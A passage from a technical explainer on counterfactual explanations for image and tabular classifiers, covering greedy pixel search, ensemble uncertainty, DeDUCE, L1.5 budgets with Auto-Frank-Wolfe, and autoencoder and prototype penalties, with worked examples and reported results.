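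If each pixel in the example could be updated five times, pixel 1 would still have the steepest gradient after reaching 1.0, so the next three steps would select it without changing anything. JSMA avoids this by removing pixels from consideration once they reach their limit. A less strict fix is to skip such a pixel only while its gradient points beyond the limit, since the gradient may later reverse.

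### The sign of the update

Unlike the list above, the pseudocode that Schut and colleagues print adds $\delta\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)$ instead of subtracting it, and picks the largest $g_i$ rather than the largest $|g_i|$. Since $g$ is the gradient of a loss, adding its sign raises the loss. On the three-pixel picture, the printed rule selects pixel 2 and raises it from 0.9 to its limit of 1.0, which lowers the target's probability from 0.20 to 0.14. Their stated objective is to minimise the loss, so the correct update has a minus sign.

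The search also needs the absolute value. Without it, even with the sign corrected, the search would pick only pixels that it should darken towards the background, as long as any remained, so it would erase ink and never add any. The published counterfactuals add ink as well as erase it. One turns a 0 into a 3 by adding a stroke in the middle and removing parts of the sides. *DeDUCE* (Höltgen, Schut and colleagues, 2021) ranks by absolute value, but its pseudocode has the same plus sign in front of the gradient of a quantity that the method should minimise. Anyone implementing either method can catch the error by checking that the target's probability rises after the first few steps.

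### Two kinds of uncertainty

This search would be little more than a slower JSMA on a single ordinary network. Schut and colleagues therefore run it on an ensemble, a group of separately trained networks whose probabilities they average. They use 50 networks for digits and 20 for tabular data. The gradient in step 2 is the average of the networks' gradients.

An ensemble helps separate two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data themselves. Some handwritten digits could be a 4 or a 9, and more training examples wouldn't remove the ambiguity. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data. Many networks fit the same training set, but they may give different answers far from the training examples. Schut and colleagues associate low aleatoric uncertainty with an unambiguous picture and low epistemic uncertainty with a realistic one.

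They measure both together with the predictive entropy of the average probability $\bar p$:

$$h(x') = -\sum_{y} \bar p(y \mid x')\,\log \bar p(y \mid x'), \qquad \bar p(y \mid x') = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m(y \mid x')$$

*Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier, 2025) describes the usual way to split this total. The average of the members' own entropies is the aleatoric part, and the rest is the epistemic part. Suppose there are two members and two classes, 4 and 9. If both members give each class a probability of one half, the total is 0.69 (with natural logarithms) and all of it is aleatoric. If one member gives 4 a probability of one and the other gives 9 a probability of one, the averaged prediction and the total are the same as before, but all of the total is now epistemic.

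Schut and colleagues prove that the objective doesn't need an explicit entropy term. The cross-entropy loss, $-\log \bar p(y' \mid x')$, has a minimum of 0, which it reaches only when the target class has probability 1 and every other class has probability 0. Each term of the entropy is then 0, and entropy can't be negative, so it is also at its minimum. Any input that minimises the loss therefore minimises the entropy. The reverse isn't true, since the entropy is also 0 if the ensemble is certain that the picture is still a 9.

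A network never gives a probability of exactly 1, but the result nearly holds at the 99 per cent threshold. With ten classes, the entropy is then at most about 0.08, compared with 2.30 when all ten are equally likely. The aleatoric and epistemic parts add up to this entropy and neither can be negative, so each is also at most about 0.08. If 50 members give the target class an average probability of 0.99, their shortfalls from 1 add up to 0.5, so no member can give it a probability below one half.

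### Does low entropy make a picture plausible?

The proof concerns only the classifier's outputs. It doesn't depend on the training data, so it would hold equally well for an ensemble trained on random labels. If all 50 members assign 99 per cent probability to a 4 when given a pattern of specks, the pattern's entropy is as low as that of a real 4. Low entropy follows by construction, but plausibility also requires the members to disagree about implausible inputs, which is an empirical question. A counterfactual package for the Julia programming language includes the greedy rule as a reusable component, described in JuliaTrustworthyAI's *Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*. Elsewhere in the package's documentation, JuliaTrustworthyAI overlooks the need for disagreement and writes that "by construction, the generated counterfactual will therefore be realistic".

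Separately trained members will probably disagree somewhat because they start from different random weights. The leftover weight of an always-blank corner pixel differs from one member to the next, so the average of $M$ such weights shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{M}$. With 10 members, the average is about a third the size of a typical single weight, and with 50 it is about a seventh. Averaging therefore removes much of the arbitrary part of the gradient while keeping what all the members learned from the data.

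Averaging can't remove faults that the members of an ensemble share. Networks trained on the same pictures tend to rely on the same misleading details, and an attack on one network often works on another. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2018), a survey, describes attackers who exploit this by training a substitute network, attacking it, and using the results against a network they can't inspect. Sokol and colleagues add that uncertainty estimates depend on the type of model. A linear classifier's confidence increases with an input's distance from its decision boundary, even where there are no data. An ensemble of similar linear classifiers would also give confident predictions there.

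Schut and colleagues tested whether entropy separates real breast cancer records from random values. A single network without adversarial training could not distinguish them. An ensemble of 50 networks with adversarial training separated them clearly. This is encouraging, but the random values were not chosen for low entropy. A counterfactual search does select for low entropy, so it can find rare implausible inputs that a random sample would almost certainly miss.

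### Results with ensembles

The 2021 comparison by Schut and colleagues is more informative because they scored the results of actual searches. They compared their method with JSMA and the prototype method, which adds penalties that pull the input towards typical examples of the target class. For each data set, they took 100 test inputs and repeated the search with ten random seeds. The housing data describe suburbs of Boston, and the classifier predicts whether the typical house price is above or below the median. IM1 is a plausibility score based on how well autoencoders reconstruct the result, and lower is better.

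| Data and measure | JSMA | Prototype method | Schut and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, IM1 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 0.98 |
| Digits, L1 distance | 14.4 | 47.7 | 38.3 |
| Breast cancer, IM1 | 1.06 | 2.81 | 0.89 |
| Breast cancer, L1 distance | 1.23 | 1.27 | 2.57 |
| Boston housing, IM1 | 1.50 | 2.55 | 0.85 |
| Boston housing, L1 distance | 0.72 | 0.73 | 1.47 |

Their method has the best plausibility score on all three data sets, but its edits are more than twice as large as JSMA's. They did not report how many features changed. On digits, the average L1 distance is 38.3 and no pixel can change by more than 1, so the edits change at least 38 pixels on average, and probably more.

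The gap between the greedy method and the prototype method is less certain than it appears in the table. On breast cancer data, the IM1 score originally published for the prototype method was not significantly different from the greedy method's. Schut and colleagues could not reproduce that score, even with the original code and a test set of the same size. On digits, they also drew the targets from a list that leaves out difficult changes, such as turning a 6 into a 2.

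They then varied the number of networks in the ensemble on digits. IM1 improved up to about 10 networks and then levelled off, so most of the 50 networks added little. This is roughly what the averaging argument predicts, because most of the reduction in random weights comes from the first few networks.

Adversarial training improved IM1 further. Schut and colleagues added pictures to the training data from a one-step attack that changed each pixel by 0.15, enough to fool an ordinary classifier 90 per cent of the time. This training also made the edits larger, which they describe as less sparse, although they measured L1 distance rather than the number of changed pixels. Larger edits are expected because a robust classifier is trained to resist small changes.

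Later work has extended the idea, mostly on tabular data. In 2025, Sokol and colleagues defined validity, plausibility and related requirements in terms of the two uncertainties and based a search method on these definitions, with and without a distance term. They found both versions highly competitive with established methods, but they did not test on images, where the problem of shared adversarial directions is most severe.

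### DeDUCE: one network instead of fifty

An ensemble is expensive to train, and many classifiers in use are single networks. Höltgen and colleagues designed DeDUCE for a single residual network, an image network built from blocks that each add a correction to their input. They replace the members' disagreement with a measure of how typical the picture's embedding is, taking the embedding $z$ after the last block. Before any search, they compute the embeddings of all the training pictures and fit one Gaussian distribution to each class. For the target class, with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the negative log density is

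$$-\log p_{y'}(z) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(z-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu) + \text{constant}$$

DeDUCE's density penalty grows as the embedding moves away from the mean of the target class, and it grows fastest in directions in which real members of that class vary little. DeDUCE uses only the Gaussian of the target class. Raising the combined density of all the classes could also pull a 9 that is being changed into another digit back towards other 9s.

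This works only if strange pictures have strange embeddings. An ordinary network may give a speckled 9 the same embedding as a genuine 4, a fault known as feature collapse. Spectral normalisation reduces this risk. It rescales the weights of each layer so that the layer can't stretch the difference between two inputs by more than a factor $c$. Suppose a block computes $h(a) = a + r(a)$ and the correction $r$ obeys that limit. Then for any two inputs $a$ and $b$,

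$$(1-c)\,\|a-b\| \ \le\ \|h(a)-h(b)\| \ \le\ (1+c)\,\|a-b\|$$

If $c$ is below 1, different inputs stay apart and similar inputs stay fairly close. This guarantee weakens with depth, since ten blocks with $c = 0.5$ could shrink a difference by a factor of 1,024. The guarantee also doesn't cover layers that reduce the number of values, because these must give some different inputs nearly the same output. Spectral normalisation therefore makes collapse less likely but doesn't rule it out.

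The search itself combines two gradients, one for the classification loss and one for the density. Their sizes can differ by several orders of magnitude, so Höltgen and colleagues divide each by the current size of its own quantity:

$$g = \frac{\nabla \ell}{\ell} \;-\; \frac{\nabla \log p_{y'}(z)}{\left|\log p_{y'}(z)\right|}$$

The rescaled formula ranks pixels by relative improvement. Suppose the loss is 2 and the log density is −500. Adding ink at pixel A changes the loss at a rate of −1 and the log density at a rate of 10. For pixel B, the rates are −0.1 and 50. Subtracting the density gradient from the loss gradient without rescaling gives −11 for A and −50.1 for B, so the search would choose B almost entirely for its effect on the density. The rescaled formula gives −0.52 for A and −0.15 for B, so the search chooses A.

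The rest follows the greedy algorithm, changing one pixel per step and limiting the updates to each pixel. Höltgen and colleagues also add a fraction of the previous step's gradient to the current one, but this altered only about 1.3 per cent of the counterfactuals.

The paper's own test of the formula shows a modest benefit. The search changed 27.4 pixels on average when it used the density alone, 24.6 with the best weighted sum of the two terms, and 24.5 with the rescaled version. The main advantage of rescaling is therefore that it avoids tuning a weight. The test measured the size of the edits and the failure rate but not plausibility, so it doesn't show whether the density term achieves its purpose of making the pictures more realistic.

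### DeDUCE against three other methods

For their main comparison in 2021, Höltgen and colleagues took five sets of 100 handwritten digits and tried to turn each digit into each of the other nine, for a total of 4,500 trials per method. Besides JSMA and the prototype method, they included REVISE, which searches the compressed codes of a generative model. They left out the ensemble method because it can't run on a single network. The AnoGAN score measures how far a picture is from the closest one that a generative model of digits can produce. Lower scores are better, and real digits average 15.4.

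| Method | Changed pixels | L1 distance | AnoGAN score | Failures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeDUCE | 21.2 | 10.7 | 22.5 | 0.0 |
| JSMA | 25.7 | 12.6 | 23.9 | 3.1 |
| Prototype method | 155.4 | 39.0 | 23.0 | 0.1 |
| REVISE | 752.5 | 53.9 | 20.1 | 26.8 |

Apart from JSMA, DeDUCE makes by far the smallest edits, and it beats JSMA in every column. Its plausibility score is not significantly different from the prototype method's. In one case, it turned a 4 into a 9 by changing three pixels. REVISE has the best plausibility score, but it changes nearly the whole picture. Most of those changes are slight, averaging 0.07 per changed pixel, compared with 0.5 for DeDUCE. A generative model redraws the background as well as the digit, so even faint differences in blank pixels count as changes.

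The differences between the methods are hard to interpret for several reasons. The averages include only the trials in which all four methods found a result, so REVISE's failures removed at least a quarter of the cases, possibly the harder ones. Only DeDUCE ran on networks with spectral normalisation, so its lead over JSMA could come partly from the network. The prototype method's results had an average target probability of only 0.42, and many were close to 0, so some of its edits did not reach the target class. The AnoGAN score favours generative models, since one model's plain reconstructions of digits scored as more realistic than the digits themselves. Höltgen and colleagues say that the scores don't always match human judgement, and they did not run a study with people.

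A later paper, *Two-step counterfactual generation for OOD examples* (2023), also fits a mixture of Gaussians to keep counterfactuals in regions of high density.

### When to stop

DeDUCE stops as soon as the target class has a probability above 50 per cent, whereas the ensemble method continues to 99 per cent. For the three-pixel classifier, the score must rise by 1.4 for the probability to reach 50 per cent and by 6.0 for it to reach 99 per cent. In the published digit results, the average L1 distance is 10.7 for DeDUCE and 38.3 for the ensemble method. The networks and the choice of targets also differ, so the threshold may account for only part of that gap. Neither group tested different thresholds on the same classifier.

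A low threshold suits someone who wants to know where the decision boundary lies, for instance to debug a particular error, because the edit contains little beyond what was needed to change the classifier's answer. But the resulting picture may be ambiguous. At 50 per cent it may be the half-faded loop that two readers would label differently, and with ten classes the entropy can be as high as 1.8. A high threshold rules out most ambiguous pictures but adds changes that only strengthen the new answer.

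A single run can produce both results, because a search that reaches 99 per cent passes 50 per cent on the way. Saving the picture when it first crosses 50 per cent and comparing it with the final one shows which pixels changed the answer and which made it more certain. The higher threshold should still suit the classifier, because robust networks can be far less confident than 99 per cent even when they are right, and a search that has to reach that level may fail or distort the picture badly.

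### Broken strokes

Digits edited this way often have rough or broken lines, which Schut and colleagues list as a failure of their method. A pen leaves a continuous stroke several pixels wide, but the search ranks each pixel separately, and nothing in the objective favours a pixel because its neighbours have ink. A classifier may respond strongly to a few well-placed pixels of a missing stroke, so the search can reach its threshold and stop while the line still has gaps.

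Papernot and colleagues had already measured this roughness in JSMA's output. The sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels was always higher for attacked digits than for unaltered ones. They suggested using this sum to detect attacks but warned that it might not work on other data. It could also be used to flag implausible counterfactuals.

Schut and colleagues argue that the overall change matters more for an explanation than the quality of the line, which is reasonable for digits. A reader who sees a dotted stroke across the top of a 4 understands that closing the loop changes the classifier's prediction. The argument is weaker for photographs, because a whisker or a shadow consists of many neighbouring pixels that must change together. Höltgen and colleagues designed DeDUCE for large image classifiers, but they tested it only on handwritten digits. Changing the 1,940 colour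 values in the earlier linear example in steps of 0.2 would take about 9,700 gradient computations and still leave only specks.

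## Spreading a limited change over an image

The greedy search leaves specks in a photograph because it ranks each pixel separately. A search can instead change every pixel at each step and limit only the total change. It looks for the image with the highest target probability within a fixed distance $\epsilon$ of the original, usually called the budget.

In *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020) computed counterfactual images this way, using the L2 distance and adversarially trained classifiers. They wanted the edits to reflect what the classifier itself had learned, so they searched over pixels without a generative model. They also ran the search with the classifier's current prediction as the target, which shows what would make it more confident in that prediction.

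### A budget instead of a penalty weight

Boreiko and colleagues prefer a budget to the weight $\lambda$ in Wachter's objective because $\lambda$ has no direct interpretation. For example, doubling all the scores of a two-class classifier leaves every decision the same but changes the loss, so the same $\lambda$ gives a different edit. The best picture within a budget stays the same, because doubling the scores doesn't affect which of two pictures has the higher target probability.

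A suitable weight can also vary from picture to picture. In 2022, Boreiko and colleagues searched with a diffusion model and a penalty on the distance. A penalty weight of 0.2 worked best for turning a cougar into a cheetah, but turning a fig into a pineapple needed 0.025. None of the weights they tried worked well for turning a coral reef into a valley. These results are only indirect evidence about Wachter's objective, because the search was of a different kind.

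On a photograph with 150,528 colour values, an L2 budget of 12 allows 144 values to change over their full range. If the change is spread evenly, the same budget allows every value to change by 0.031 of its range, or about 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an image file.

A budget guarantees neither a valid edit nor the smallest one. The search keeps raising the target probability after the class has changed, so it changes an easy image more than necessary. On a difficult image, it may use up the budget without reaching the target class.

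### How the distance shapes the edit

The distance determines how the search divides the budget among the pixels. For a short step, the gain in log probability is approximately $\sum_i g_i\delta_i$, where $g$ is the gradient of the log probability and $\delta$ is the change. The best step maximises this sum subject to $\sum_i|\delta_i|^p \le \epsilon^p$. At the best step, a little more of the budget must bring the same gain on every pixel, since otherwise moving some of it from one pixel to another would help. Changing pixel $i$ slightly further gains $|g_i|$ per unit of change and uses up the budget at a rate of $p|\delta_i|^{p-1}$. If the ratio of the two is the same everywhere, then for $p$ above 1

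$$|\delta_i| \ \propto\ |g_i|^{1/(p-1)}$$

This holds as long as no pixel reaches its minimum or maximum value. The table shows the formula's results for three pixels with the gradient (4, 2, 1).

| $p$ | Exponent $1/(p-1)$ | Share of the total absolute change (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none (limiting case) | 100, 0, 0 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 76, 19, 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 57, 29, 14 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 41, 33, 26 |

With L1, the search changes one pixel to its limit before moving to the next, so L1 edits of photographs tend to contain isolated pixels in extreme colours. With L2, each pixel changes in proportion to its gradient. A photograph has many background pixels with small gradients, and their small changes together visibly alter the background. Boreiko and colleagues observed both faults in 2022 and proposed L1.5 as a compromise.

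L1.5 concentrates the change but leaves few pixels exactly as they were. A pixel whose gradient is a hundredth of the largest still changes, but by only a ten-thousandth as much. Even if the pixel with the largest gradient moves over its full range, the other moves by 0.0001 of that range, far less than one brightness step. A count of changed features would include this pixel, although nobody could see the difference. Saving the counterfactual as an ordinary image file rounds such changes away, so it is worth running the classifier again on the saved file.

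### Respecting the pixel limits

Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. Some earlier attacks calculated the step without these limits and then clipped the result, which left part of the budget unused. Suppose the three pixels with gradient (4, 2, 1) have values of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.5, and the L1.5 budget is 0.6. The formula would raise the first pixel by 0.55, but that pixel can rise by only 0.3.

| Calculation | Changes to the three pixels | L1.5 length | Predicted gain |
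|---|---|---|---|
| No pixel limits | 0.55, 0.14, 0.03 | 0.60 | 2.5 |
| Clipped afterwards | 0.30, 0.14, 0.03 | 0.37 | 1.5 |
| Limits included | 0.30, 0.41, 0.10 | 0.60 | 2.1 |

Including the limits from the start gives the unused budget to the other two pixels. Boreiko and colleagues prove that the best change then has the form

$$\delta_i = \mathrm{sign}(g_i)\,\min\left\{r_i,\ \left(\frac{|g_i|}{p\,\mu}\right)^{1/(p-1)}\right\}$$

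where $r_i$ is the room that pixel $i$ has left in the direction of its gradient. The number $\mu$ is the same for all pixels. Lowering it increases the change to every pixel that has not reached its limit, and the right value is the one that uses exactly the whole budget. An algorithm can find it by sorting the values of $\mu$ at which each pixel reaches its limit, in time proportional to $d\log d$ for $d$ features. In their tests on CIFAR-10, including the limits gave a consistent but small improvement over clipping.

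### Auto-Frank-Wolfe

The formula gives the best step for one fixed gradient, but a deep network's gradient changes as the image changes, so the search has to repeat the calculation. When a step leaves the permitted set, projected gradient descent has to return to the nearest permitted image. For L2, this projection only requires shrinking the change, and for L1 there is a fast algorithm, but no comparable method exists for L1.5.

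The Frank-Wolfe algorithm, a general method for optimising within a limited set, does not need a projection. Boreiko and colleagues adapted it for counterfactuals and called their version Auto-Frank-Wolfe:

1. Start from a picture $x'$ within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient $g$ of $\log p(y' \mid x')$ at $x'$.
3. Use the formula above to find the best change $\delta$ for this gradient, measured from the original $x$. Call the resulting picture $s = x + \delta$.
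4. Mix the two pictures: $x' \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,x' + \eta\,s$, with a step size $\eta$ between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat from step 2, reducing $\eta$ as the search proceeds. After 75 steps, keep the picture with the highest target probability.

The budget and the pixel limits together define a convex set, so any mixture of two permitted pictures is also permitted. The new picture is a mixture of $x'$ and $s$, which are both in the set, so it needs no projection.

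The "Auto" refers to the step size. Earlier versions of the algorithm for attacks used a fixed value or schedule that had to be tuned by hand. Boreiko and colleagues set $\eta = M/\sqrt{k+2}$ at step $k$, with $M$ starting at 2, and multiply $M$ by 0.75 whenever progress stalls. To detect a stall, they check whether enough of the recent steps raised the objective and whether the best value so far is still improving. These tests come from AutoPGD, a projected-gradient attack that adjusts its step size automatically.

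An implementation should cap $\eta$ at 1. If $k$ starts at 0, the first two values are 1.41 and 1.15, so the mixture in step 4 would overshoot $s$ and could leave the permitted set. If $M$ were never reduced, the step size would still be 0.23 at the end of the search, so the image settles only if $M$ is reduced.

In 2022, Boreiko and colleagues compared Auto-Frank-Wolfe with nine fixed step sizes and six decreasing schedules on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using an L2 budget of 12. Auto-Frank-Wolfe reached a higher average log probability than all fifteen. AutoPGD did slightly better, but it needs a projection. On CIFAR-10, a tuned decreasing schedule did better, but it would need new tuning for each classifier and distance.

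For each counterfactual, they run five searches from random starting points and keep the best result. The five searches take 375 gradient computations in total, compared with about 9,700 for the greedy search in the earlier linear example. They use Auto-Frank-Wolfe for L1.5 and AutoPGD for L1 and L2. The two methods reached similar final probabilities when both ran with L2, so the choice of method probably doesn't explain the differences in results between the distances.

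### Comparing the three distances on photographs

A budget of 50 under one distance has no fixed equivalent under another. Boreiko and colleagues chose their ImageNet budgets so that the average target probability was high and meaningful changes were visible. The table shows the changes each budget allows in a photograph with 150,528 colour values, ignoring the pixels' starting values.

| Distance | Budget | Values that could change over their full range | Change if spread evenly (brightness steps) |
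|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 400 | 400 | 0.7 |
| L1.5 | 50 | 353 | 4.5 |
| L2 | 12 | 144 | 7.9 |

The L1 budget allows the most extreme changes to individual pixels but hardly any change spread evenly over the image, while the L2 budget allows the least extreme changes and the most evenly spread change. The L1.5 edits had an average L2 length of 11.0, close to the L2 budget of 12, so the comparison between L1.5 and L2 is reasonably fair.

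The main results from 2022 are for a ResNet-50 trained adversarially with L2 attacks, then for a few more passes with L1 and L∞ attacks. A lower FID is better, and unusual photographs are those unlike the training data.

| Measure | L1 | L1.5 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID, test photographs | 9.6 | 6.9 | 7.9 |
| FID, unusual photographs | 35.7 | 22.6 | 23.1 |
| Overlap with the object (0 to 1) | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
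| Rated realistic (%) | 37.6 | 49.4 | 43.8 |
| Rated meaningful (%) | 62.0 | 72.5 | 73.6 |
| Rated subtle (%) | 46.5 | 65.8 | 55.6 |

L1 comes last in every row. L1.5 has slightly better FID scores than L2, but its lead depends on the classifier. On ImageNet, L1.5 has the better average FID for all three robust networks whose training included L1 attacks. L2 has the better average for the two robust networks trained without them (15.6 against 16.4, and 22.0 against 23.8). This is probably because L1.5 puts larger changes on fewer pixels, and a classifier trained only against more evenly spread changes may have less reliable gradients for such concentrated changes.

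The CIFAR-10 results are also close. Boreiko and colleagues report an average FID of 19.1 for L2 and 19.5 for L1.5 on the network with the best scores. For another network, two tables in the longer version of their paper give different L1.5 averages, 26.3 and 28.8, one below and one above the L2 average of 26.7. So a lead of less than one point is weak evidence for either distance.

### Where the changes fall

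The evidence that L1.5 keeps changes on the object is stronger. Boreiko and colleagues used 2,048 photographs, each with a single object outlined. With L1.5, 57 per cent of the total change fell inside the outline, compared with 45 per cent with L2. The change was on average 14.4 pixels from the object with L1.5 and 21.2 pixels with L2.

One example compares three edits meant to turn a Samoyed, a large white dog, into a Pomeranian. The L2 edit raised the predicted probability of Pomeranian to 99 per cent, but its changes were on average 78 pixels away from the dog. The L1.5 edit reached 94 per cent, with changes an average of 3 pixels away. The L1 edit stayed almost entirely on the dog but reached only 33 per cent.

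The overlap score in the table compares the object with the smallest set of pixels that accounts for 95 per cent of the change. It is the area the two share divided by the area they cover together. L1 edits score poorly because they change only a small part of the object. A good edit that changed only a dog's ears would also score poorly, and some valid edits have to extend beyond the object's outline, for instance to make an animal larger. The score can help detect a heavily altered background, but a higher score does not always mean a better explanation.

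### What the participants preferred

The ratings come from 18 participants, who saw the L1, L1.5 and L2 counterfactuals for each of 94 photographs. They marked which ones were realistic, which introduced meaningful features of the target class, and which made subtle but understandable changes. They could mark several or none.

L1.5 led L2 by 10.2 percentage points on subtlety and 5.6 on realism. L2 led by 1.1 points on meaningful features, too small a difference to favour either. Participants thus thought both showed the target class about equally well, and preferred L1.5 mainly because it changed the image less.

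Raters judged even the L1.5 edits realistic less than half the time. The ratings cover only the L1-trained network, where FID also favoured L1.5. They also measure only people's opinions of the pictures. Testing whether the pictures helped people understand the classifier would require checking how well they could predict its behaviour.

### When a more even change works better

Concentrating the change can be a disadvantage in photographs of the retina, where diabetic retinopathy leaves many small lesions. *Visual explanations for the detection of diabetic retinopathy from retinal fundus images* (Boreiko, Ilanchezian and colleagues, 2022) compared L1.5, L2 and L4 on a classifier for the disease. The classifier averaged the probabilities of an ordinary network and a robust one. It was 89.7 per cent accurate, about the same as the ordinary network alone, while the robust network alone was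 78.4 per cent accurate.

When the search made a diseased eye look more diseased, the L1.5 edits were sparser but "cartoon-like". The L4 edits looked much more natural and added new lesions in plausible places. This fits the formula, since L4 gives the less sensitive pixels a larger share of the change and can alter many parts of the retina together.

The measurements don't show which distance is best for this task. On 41 pictures with outlined lesions, the overlap between the lesions and the most strongly changed pixels was 0.13 for L1.5 and 0.12 for both L2 and L4, a difference much smaller than the variation between pictures. The researchers preferred L4 because of how the pictures looked to them. They still think exaggerated edits can be useful as a cartoon of what the classifier treats as the disease.

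L1.5 is a reasonable starting point for a photograph with one main object, and a larger $p$ is worth trying if the relevant features are scattered or the edit looks too harsh.

### Choosing the budget

The budget has to be larger than the radius used in adversarial training, because the training discourages the classifier from changing its answer within that radius. For L2, the budget was four times the training radius on ImageNet (12 and 3) and usually five times on CIFAR-10 (2.5 and 0.5).

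To allow the same average change per value in a larger picture, a budget must also grow in proportion to $d^{1/p}$. An ImageNet photograph has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 picture, so the L1.5 budget of 6 that Boreiko and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 would correspond to about 80 on ImageNet. They used 50, which is much tighter relative to the picture's size. This helps explain why their CIFAR-10 edits could sometimes turn a ship into a cat, while many ImageNet edits worked only between similar classes. For ImageNet, they therefore grouped related classes with WordNet, a database of word meanings, and chose targets from the same group as the original class.

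No single budget suits every image, even when the classes are related. Boreiko and colleagues recommend letting the user vary the radius and watch the edit change, or showing the results for several radii side by side. In one of their examples, the L1.5 search turned a photograph of a coral reef into a valley and a volcano. The short version of their paper gives the following target probabilities.

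| Target | Budget 50 | Budget 75 | Budget 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valley | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Volcano | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For the volcano, a budget of 75 is enough, and a larger one only changes the image more. The valley keeps improving up to 100. A good choice is the smallest budget at which a person can recognise the new features and the probability has nearly stopped rising.

A budget that is too small leaves the change of class incomplete. When Boreiko and colleagues tried to turn a football into a tennis ball, it was still recognisable as a football even with an L1.5 budget of 100. Its pixels were mostly black or white, and yellow is far from both. Turning a white pixel yellow means lowering its blue value from 1 to 0. A budget of 100 allows 1,000 such changes, which covers about 2 per cent of the pixels in a 224 by 224 photograph.

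The target probability was also a warning sign. It stayed below 80 per cent for the tennis ball, whereas successful edits usually reached at least 97 per cent. Both figures are from after calibration, which rescales the classifier's scores so that its confidence matches its accuracy on other pictures. Without calibration, the robust ImageNet network was underconfident, so a low probability could have been due to that underconfidence rather than the budget.

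A partial edit can be informative even if the resulting image is implausible. When an image of a compass was edited toward the class "digital watch", digits appeared on the compass's face, but the rest of the compass remained. This shows that the classifier associates digits with digital watches.

Raising the budget doesn't fix every poor edit. Editing a seaside picture toward the class "crutch" produced a ghostly crutch on top of a flagpole, because the scene had no natural place for one. The classifier may also have learned the wrong features, such as a watermark, in which case a larger budget makes them more prominent.

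A larger budget can also introduce new faults. Boreiko and colleagues used L4 budgets of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 to make a diseased eye look healthy in retinal pictures. As the budget grew, the probability of "healthy" rose from 0.74 to 0.95, 0.99 and 1.00, but the search also covered more and more of the lesions, partly with artificial blood vessels. Someone who chose the budget by probability alone would pick the largest one, which altered the picture most.

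Some later methods set a target probability instead of a distance. Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *FiRe*, stop their search when the probability passes a threshold or the search reaches its limit on updates. Their method edits images with a generative model, but the stopping rule doesn't depend on one. With a distance budget, one can run the search at increasing radii and keep the first picture that passes the threshold, which avoids making a large change to a picture that needs only a small one.

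## Penalising implausible inputs and counting changed features

A search within a distance budget is guided only by the classifier, and an L1.5 budget leaves few pixels unchanged. Other methods add to the objective a penalty that grows as the image becomes less like real data, and after each gradient step they reset small changes to zero. The penalty must be differentiable so that it contributes a gradient. The penalty matters most with ordinary classifiers, whose gradients tend to produce specks.

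### Reconstruction error

After training on real examples, an autoencoder should compress and rebuild similar pictures accurately and strange ones badly, so the difference between its input and its output can serve as a penalty. Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations based on the Missing*, used this penalty in their contrastive explanation method. With $x' = x + \delta$, they minimise

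$$c\,\ell(x') + \beta\|\delta\|_1 + \|\delta\|_2^2 + \gamma\,\|x' - \mathrm{AE}(x')\|_2^2$$

The loss $\ell$ is the score of the original class minus the highest score among the other classes, with a floor so that increasing the other class's lead beyond a set margin doesn't reduce the loss further. Any other class can be the result, so a user can't choose the target when there are more than two classes. The search can also only add to the input, so it can't, for example, open the loop of a 9. It returns a "pertinent negative", something whose absence supports the current class, such as the short bar at the top that would turn a 3 into a 5. The method also runs a second search for a "pertinent positive", a minimal part of the picture that is enough on its own for the model to predict the original class.

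Dhurandhar and colleagues' evidence for the autoencoder term comes only from their 2018 tests on digits. There, the autoencoder made the added strokes thicker and easier to read, such as the bar that turns a 4 into a 9. They show examples of this but don't measure plausibility. Autoencoders need a lot of data, and they judged that they had too little to use the term for brain scans of 293 people, each with a 200-by-200 table of correlations. They also left it out for invoices, because every permitted combination of values seemed reasonable.

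The typical failure is that the penalty doesn't depend on the target class. *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes* (Van Looveren and Klaise, 2019) shows a 5 that a search with this penalty had turned into a "3". Only the classifier labelled it a 3, and the autoencoder reconstructed it as a clear 5. After a small edit, the nearest realistic picture is usually the original, so the penalty may pull the search back towards it. An autoencoder can also be too good at copying. One that reproduced every input perfectly would give static a penalty of zero, so it is worth testing the autoencoder on noise and adversarially altered pictures before relying on it.

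### Class prototypes

Van Looveren and Klaise introduced the prototype method that appeared in the earlier comparisons. They run the classifier on a sample of training data, encode the pictures with the first half of an autoencoder, and average the $K$ codes of each class that lie nearest to the code of the original input. This average is the class's prototype. The search targets the class with the nearest prototype, and the new term is

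$$\theta\,\big\|\mathrm{ENC}(x') - \mathrm{proto}_{y'}\big\|_2^2$$

Their 2019 comparison covers 1,500 digit counterfactuals for each combination of terms, with $K = 5$. Every combination includes the L1 and L2 distances. IM1 is the autoencoder-based plausibility score from the earlier comparison of greedy methods, and lower scores are better.

| Other terms in the objective | Gradient steps | IM1 |
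|---|---|---|
| Classification loss | 5,158 | 1.56 |
| Classification loss, autoencoder | 2,380 | 1.36 |
| Classification loss, prototype | 835 | 1.16 |
| Classification loss, autoencoder, prototype | 497 | 1.21 |
| Prototype only | 777 | 1.10 |

The prototype improves plausibility much more than the autoencoder does, and adding the autoencoder to the prototype makes the score slightly worse. The best score comes from leaving out the classification loss, which is a concern for anyone who wants to explain a classifier. In the last row, the classifier only labels the sample and confirms that the class has changed, while the encoder determines the direction of the edit. A second classifier that gave the sample the same labels would get almost the same counterfactuals, even if it relied on different features.

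Plausibility improved at first as $K$ grew, because the prototype moved away from the border with the original class, but it got worse when the prototype was the average of every example in the class. Averaging is likely to cause problems for a class with two distinct forms, such as 7s with and without a crossbar, because the average code may correspond to neither.

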